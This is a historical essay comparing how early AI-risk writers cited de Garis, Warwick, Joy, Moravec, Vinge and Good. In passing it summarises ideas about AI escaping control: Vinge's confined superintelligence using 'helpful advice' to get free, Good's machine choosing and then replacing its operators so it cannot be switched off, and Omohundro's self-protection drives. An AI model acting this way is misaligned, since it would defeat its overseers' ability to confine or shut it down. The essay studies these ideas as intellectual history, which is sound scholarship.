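Members of the early risk community took more care over their papers than over their mailing-list posts. One of those papers, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), cited de Garis once, in a passage about computer chips. Manufacturers can't simply make chips much larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw, and one flaw can ruin it. Bostrom suggested that evolvable hardware could tolerate such errors, and he cited a 1997 work by de Garis. Circuits that evolve on a flawed chip are selected for working despite the flaw. This was a sensible use of de Garis's research, but it had nothing to do with his warning.

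Bostrom could easily have cited the warning too, because near the end of his paper he described two sides that are recognizably de Garis's Terrans and Cosmists, though he didn't use those names or mention a war. He asked whether people would build a superintelligence once they could. He expected money and military advantage to overcome any resistance until machines reached the human level. After that, he thought strong political forces might oppose further work because they saw a threat to human survival. But the work might well continue, since some people would not mind machines gradually replacing humans, and others would be driven by profit, curiosity or ideology.

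Bostrom thought this political question depended on the machines' goals. He expected development to continue if policymakers could be sure that AIs would not endanger people. He wrote that it was "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee this by shaping a superintelligence's motives.

Bostrom had probably heard of the artilect war. He knew of de Garis's hardware, and in the paper he thanks Finney, Hanson and Sandberg for their comments. Finney had described the war in a post to the Extropians in August 1997, a few months before Bostrom did his calculations, though no document shows that Bostrom read the post.

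Still, the missing citation proves little about de Garis in particular. In the same paper, Bostrom relied on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but named neither Good nor Vinge in the main text. He did name Moravec, but only for engineering. Moravec had compared the human retina with computer vision and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Bostrom's own upper estimate was a thousand times higher, at 10¹⁷. That difference is about ten doublings of computer speed, so Moravec's figure brought the expected date forward by ten to fifteen years. Bostrom did not mention that Moravec had also written about the danger from machines.

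### Five works and six names

Four later works allow a wider comparison. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), Bostrom argued that human-level AI might well arrive within fifty years. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, ending in 1993. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed proposals for keeping superintelligent machines from doing harm. Kaj Sotala, then working at MIRI (the renamed Singularity Institute), and Yampolskiy surveyed such proposals again at much greater length in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015).

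The table lists the main subjects on which each work names or cites each man. For Bostrom's two papers, it covers only the main text.

| Work | de Garis | Warwick | Joy | Moravec | Vinge | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | evolvable hardware | not named | wrote later | the brain's computing power | not named | not named |
| Bostrom, 2000 | not named | not named | not named | growth in computing power | the singularity | not named |
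| Muehlhauser, up to 1993 | not named | wrote later | wrote later | building AI despite the danger | confining a machine | intelligence explosion, motives |
| Yampolskiy | the war, replacing humanity | cyborgs | relinquishment | control by law | confining a machine | intelligence explosion |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | the war, arms races, cyborgs | jobs, cyborgs, switching off | relinquishment | uploading, taxes | confining a machine | intelligence explosion, switching off |

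This sample does not include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's main papers, so it cannot show whether the community's best-known works cited the two men.

Bostrom's 2000 paper again discussed a subject close to de Garis's. He pointed out that AIs could be independent agents and not just tools. If designers could control their motives, he wrote, the machines might become a class of highly capable "slaves", though that word could mislead if they wanted only to serve. He expected the ethical and political debates to become intense as such machines drew nearer. De Garis had been predicting an intense political debate for eleven years, but the paper's main text does not mention him.

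De Garis's absence from the timeline is more informative, because his essays of 1989 and 1990 fall within its period. Muehlhauser credited the novelist Samuel Butler with calling for war against machines in 1863. He cited two books from 1966, Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* and C. M. Cade's *Other Worlds Than Ours*, for the idea that an arms race between countries could bring on a machine takeover. He had no entry for a conflict among humans over whether to build the machines, or for a machine that loses its morals by experimenting on itself. De Garis had written about both by 1990, and since Muehlhauser was looking for new ideas, both belonged on his list.

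Muehlhauser described the timeline as incomplete, and he may not have known the 1990 essay. When a reader doubted that the post was worth his time, he answered that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but he hadn't found one. In the same year, he counted Warwick's *March of the Machines* and Joy's essay among the works that brought AI risk to a wide public, but he included nothing by de Garis.

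The community also cited few earlier writers in general. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could discern, there were no major works on the subject for him to cite. But according to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good had written in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, researchers in the neighbouring field of machine ethics formed a separate community and mostly studied the moral decisions of present-day systems. If Yudkowsky overlooked Good, who shared his main concern, he could also have overlooked de Garis without any special reason.

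### What the surveys did with the warnings

Yampolskiy began with the problem of goal specification, using the example of a machine that makes everyone happy by having surgeons fix a permanent smile on every face. He sorted the proposed solutions into groups and placed de Garis in two that are nearly opposite.

The first group consists of ways to prevent anyone from developing such machines. De Garis comes directly after Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who attacked university researchers with bombs. Yampolskiy noted that de Garis "prophesized, but not advocated" a war. He quoted de Garis's forecast of billions of deaths, and later wrote that a violent struggle might come but that he would not consider it a real solution. De Garis had offered it only as a prediction of what other people would do, which fits poorly in a review of solutions.

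The second mention places de Garis among thinkers who would let the machines replace humanity. Yampolskiy quoted his remark to the *New York Times Magazine* about godlike machines, citing Wikipedia's article on de Garis. An academic reviewer therefore presented de Garis's view partly through a remark to the press, which is some evidence that publicity affected how scholars later saw him. Yampolskiy allowed that de Garis might be playing devil's advocate.

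Both entries have some basis, since de Garis was divided. But they omit his reasons for expecting the war, in particular his argument that the Terrans would have to attack before the artilects existed.

In this review, Yampolskiy judged that joining the machines was feasible, "in particular the cyborgs option", and likely to work, though he feared that people might lose their humanity in the process. He thought Friendly AI was very likely to work if someone implemented it correctly, but nobody knew how to do that. He therefore rated Warwick's remedy at least as highly as the community's own. His verdict was too generous because he did not address de Garis's objection that the machine part of a cyborg would do nearly all the thinking.

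Sotala and Yampolskiy did deal with it. Their survey is also better evidence about the community, because Sotala belonged to it and he and Yampolskiy thank Muehlhauser for extensive help and Sandberg and Hanson for comments. It appeared online in December 2014, at the end of the early period. One footnote lists eighteen works whose authors argue that AI might be a catastrophic or existential risk, including works by all six men in the table. A member of the community had therefore cited both de Garis and Warwick for their warnings by the end of 2014. The survey cites Moravec in at least nine places, Warwick and Good in at least eight each, de Garis in at least six, and Joy and Vinge in at least three each.

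Sotala and Yampolskiy also argued briefly with de Garis. They attributed to him the view that human extinction might not matter, because the inhabitants of one planet are insignificant on the scale of the galaxy and the machines would be more intelligent than people. They answered that this view equates intelligence with value. Following Bostrom, they pointed out that a civilization of very intelligent machines might have no conscious experience and nothing like love, humour or friendship. They added that people should be able to improve on humanity without killing anyone now alive. This is a good reply to de Garis's Cosmist side, but it does not address his horror at the thought of billions of deaths.

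Sotala and Yampolskiy took de Garis's objection to the cyborg upgrade seriously and noted that Kurzweil had made the same one. Kurzweil supported connecting brains to computers but thought it would keep people level with machines for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought an artificial extension might leave a person's values intact if it worked like the rest of the brain and merged with it gradually, but that a very different kind of program might not.

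They listed merging with machines, which Warwick favored, among the most promising responses for the medium term. But they rejected implants because a partly biological brain would still hold its owner back, which is close to the reason de Garis had given in 2001. They preferred uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind, though Warwick doubted that this would help. They also expected AIs to outperform even uploaded people eventually, so they hoped at most that this approach would give people time to develop safe AI.

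Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the artilect war itself one sentence, in a passage on outlawing AI. They compared it with a similar argument by George Annas and colleagues, who feared a war between ordinary humans and genetically engineered ones and wanted a ban on inheritable modifications. They did not say whether they found de Garis's forecast plausible.

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave more space to war between countries. They cited de Garis, among others, for the point that limiting research in one country might encourage others to go faster. They also described an argument by the economist James Miller, who suggested that a country losing the race to build AI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected to lose most of its own people in the retaliation. De Garis's Terrans would likewise attack because they would soon be helpless, but they would be trying to stop anyone from building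 the machine, not to build it first. Sotala and Yampolskiy called an AI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. So by 2014 some people connected with the community were thinking about wars over AI, but not much about the one de Garis predicted.

### Goertzel and the 2008 conference

De Garis had more support among people trying to build general AI. In 2008 he presented the artilect war at their first conference, whose proceedings Ben Goertzel helped to edit. Goertzel (2015) still drew on de Garis's work in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, agreeing with him that anyone who expects AI to end up only modestly smarter than people has not understood how much intelligence the universe's matter and energy could support. Goertzel was endorsing the idea of artilects but not the prediction of a war, which he had found unconvincing years before.

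Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", from the same conference, argued that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources, protect itself and improve itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy relied on it repeatedly, beginning with their explanation of why a machine that is merely indifferent to people could kill them. De Garis and Omohundro had the same venue in the same year, so a lack of access to the right audience cannot explain why their papers fared so differently. Unlike de Garis, Omohundro had no television films or failed brain machine behind him, so the comparison cannot rule out publicity or engineering as the reason. But Omohundro also offered a list of drives that researchers could use to check a proposed design for problems, without accepting a whole story about the future.

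De Garis made his paper harder to use by citing only his own book and ending with a recommendation for a BBC programme in which he and Kurzweil disagree. He and the risk community overlooked each other in much the same way. He wrote that the philosophical community was "largely unaware of the issue", although Bostrom, a philosopher, had published on superintelligence ten years earlier. De Garis might have found allies, or at least informed critics, by reading Bostrom.

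### Joy, Moravec, Vinge and Good

If de Garis and Warwick lost their audience because of something they did, other people who did the same thing should have lost theirs. The most useful comparison is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in 2000. Yudkowsky mocked him and de Garis in the same post. Joy was at least as unwelcome to people who wanted superintelligence soon, because he asked researchers to give up work on it.

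Yet later writers argued with Joy at some length. Yampolskiy described Joy's plan for enforcement, which would need inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale. He objected that there was no world government to pass such a law and that some rogue scientist would break it. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who called Joy's article "much-discussed", reported two other replies. The sociologist James Hughes thought that a ban would only move the research to other countries, and that the ban on biological weapons was a poor model because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology. Kurzweil accepted bans on some dangerous parts of a technology but not on the whole. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment because no society had ever permanently given up such a general and useful technology. A defender of Joy could answer these objections, whereas the surveys gave the artilect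 war only a few lines and did not argue against it.

Moravec resembles de Garis more closely, since he too thought machines would displace people. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, he argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that people have little choice except to build them. He reasoned that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture would be more likely to survive it. Moravec was therefore no less willing than de Garis to risk humanity's survival, yet he was still one of the community's favourite authors.

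Later writers could use separate parts of Moravec's work. Bostrom used his figure for the brain's computing power. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed his proposal for uploading, his laws to make robots safe and obedient, and his plan to support people by taxation. The taxation plan is close to the idea that had made Sandberg's economist laugh, but it was definite enough to discuss.

Vinge contributed a self-contained argument against relying on confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In a year, the masters would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about half a minute, so the prisoner would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser both quoted this as a reason to doubt that people could safely confine a superintelligence. Writers kept using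 the argument even though Vinge was hardly reassuring and it rules out one remedy without offering another.

Good had anticipated much of what Warwick said. In 1970, as Muehlhauser recounts, he explained why people might be unable to switch off a very intelligent machine. It could recommend older men who did not fear losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation". Warwick warned about the off switch twenty-seven years later and said less about motives, so anyone who wanted to cite the point could find a fuller version in Good. This is a simple reason for neglecting Warwick that does not depend on his chip or reputation. It applies less well to de Garis, because nobody on the timeline had described the war he predicted.

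The next table applies the five proposed causes to all six men. A dash means that the works compared here give too little evidence for an answer.

| Proposed cause | de Garis | Warwick | Joy | Moravec | Vinge | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sought publicity | yes | yes | yes | popular books | – | – |
| Offered no remedy | doubted his own | no | no | no | mostly | no |
| Left out machines' goals | no, but gave up on them | largely | his remedy avoids them | no | – | no |
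| His machines fell short | yes | partly | had none | – | had none | had none |
| Threatened the wish for superintelligence | partly | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Publicity alone does not explain why de Garis and Warwick were sidelined, since Joy also had a great deal of it and got detailed replies. Stunts and exaggerated results might still have lost them readers. Joy's case can't settle this, because he did not announce the first shot of a war or call himself a cyborg.

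People used Vinge's work even though he offered no remedy. The lack of a remedy does help explain how the two surveys treated de Garis, because the surveys were meant to collect remedies. But it can't explain how they treated Warwick, since they discussed his implants as a remedy.

Writers used both Joy's relinquishment and Vinge's argument about confinement, though neither depends on a machine's goals, so a warning could get attention without discussing goals. Writers on AI risk did become more interested in goals over time, which gave them more reason to use Good and Omohundro and less reason to return to de Garis's story about two human camps. But this interest should have helped his 1990 passage on "moral circuits", which none of the five works mentions.

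The comparison cannot show whether failed engineering led the community to sideline de Garis and Warwick, because only they had offered their own machines as early versions of the danger. Moravec's case is weak evidence that a warner could still be cited after a disappointment. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. This did not refute the estimate, which concerned only computing power, and Sotala and Yampolskiy were still citing it nine years later.

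Enthusiasts' wish for superintelligence explains the tone of their responses better than it explains which warnings they paid attention to. Goertzel recalled that in the late 1990s Yudkowsky seemed "more excited than frightened" by the Singularity, and apparently hoped to solve the problem of friendly AI himself before anyone else built an unfriendly one. This recollection is useful support for Yudkowsky's own account because Goertzel knew him then and often disagreed with him. Enthusiasts answered Joy's proposal, which they had every reason to dislike, but hardly answered de Garis, whom they had less reason to dislike because he hoped that someone would build artilects.

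Good, Vinge, Moravec and Joy each supplied something that a later author could use or attack on its own, such as a mechanism, an estimate or a policy. Warwick did too with the cyborg upgrade, which the surveys discussed more than his prediction of machine rule. De Garis supplied evolvable hardware, which Bostrom used, but his war was a long forecast about politics, and a reader could do little with it except believe it or not. The five explanations leave out this difference, which fits most of the cases. It has a weakness too, because someone could have taken up de Garis's argument about striking first as easily as Vinge's argument about confinement.

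Personal influence may also have mattered. Yudkowsky had dismissed de Garis by June 2000. Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky had earlier expressed every big idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though he admitted that this wording was not quite fair to Bostrom. If Goertzel was even roughly right, a few people's early choices about what to read could have shaped the literature for fifteen years.

These comparisons rest on six men, and several of the proposed causes occur together in the same person. Citations are also a rough measure of influence. An author can use an idea but forget its source, or cite a book without having thought about it, and a survey with more than 300 references can include almost everyone who wrote on the subject.

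The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Joy, Moravec, Vinge and Good are the obvious people to compare with de Garis and Warwick because they are well known, but they are well known partly because other writers discussed them. A fairer comparison would include warners not chosen for their fame, such as Cade. In 1966 he predicted that countries would have to hand control to intelligent machines or submit to countries that had. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also considered gradually replacing parts of the human body with machinery. This was an early form of Warwick's upgrade, published thirty years before Warwick's, yet Cade never became a standard reference like Good. Compared with Cade, de Garis and Warwick did not fare unusually badly.
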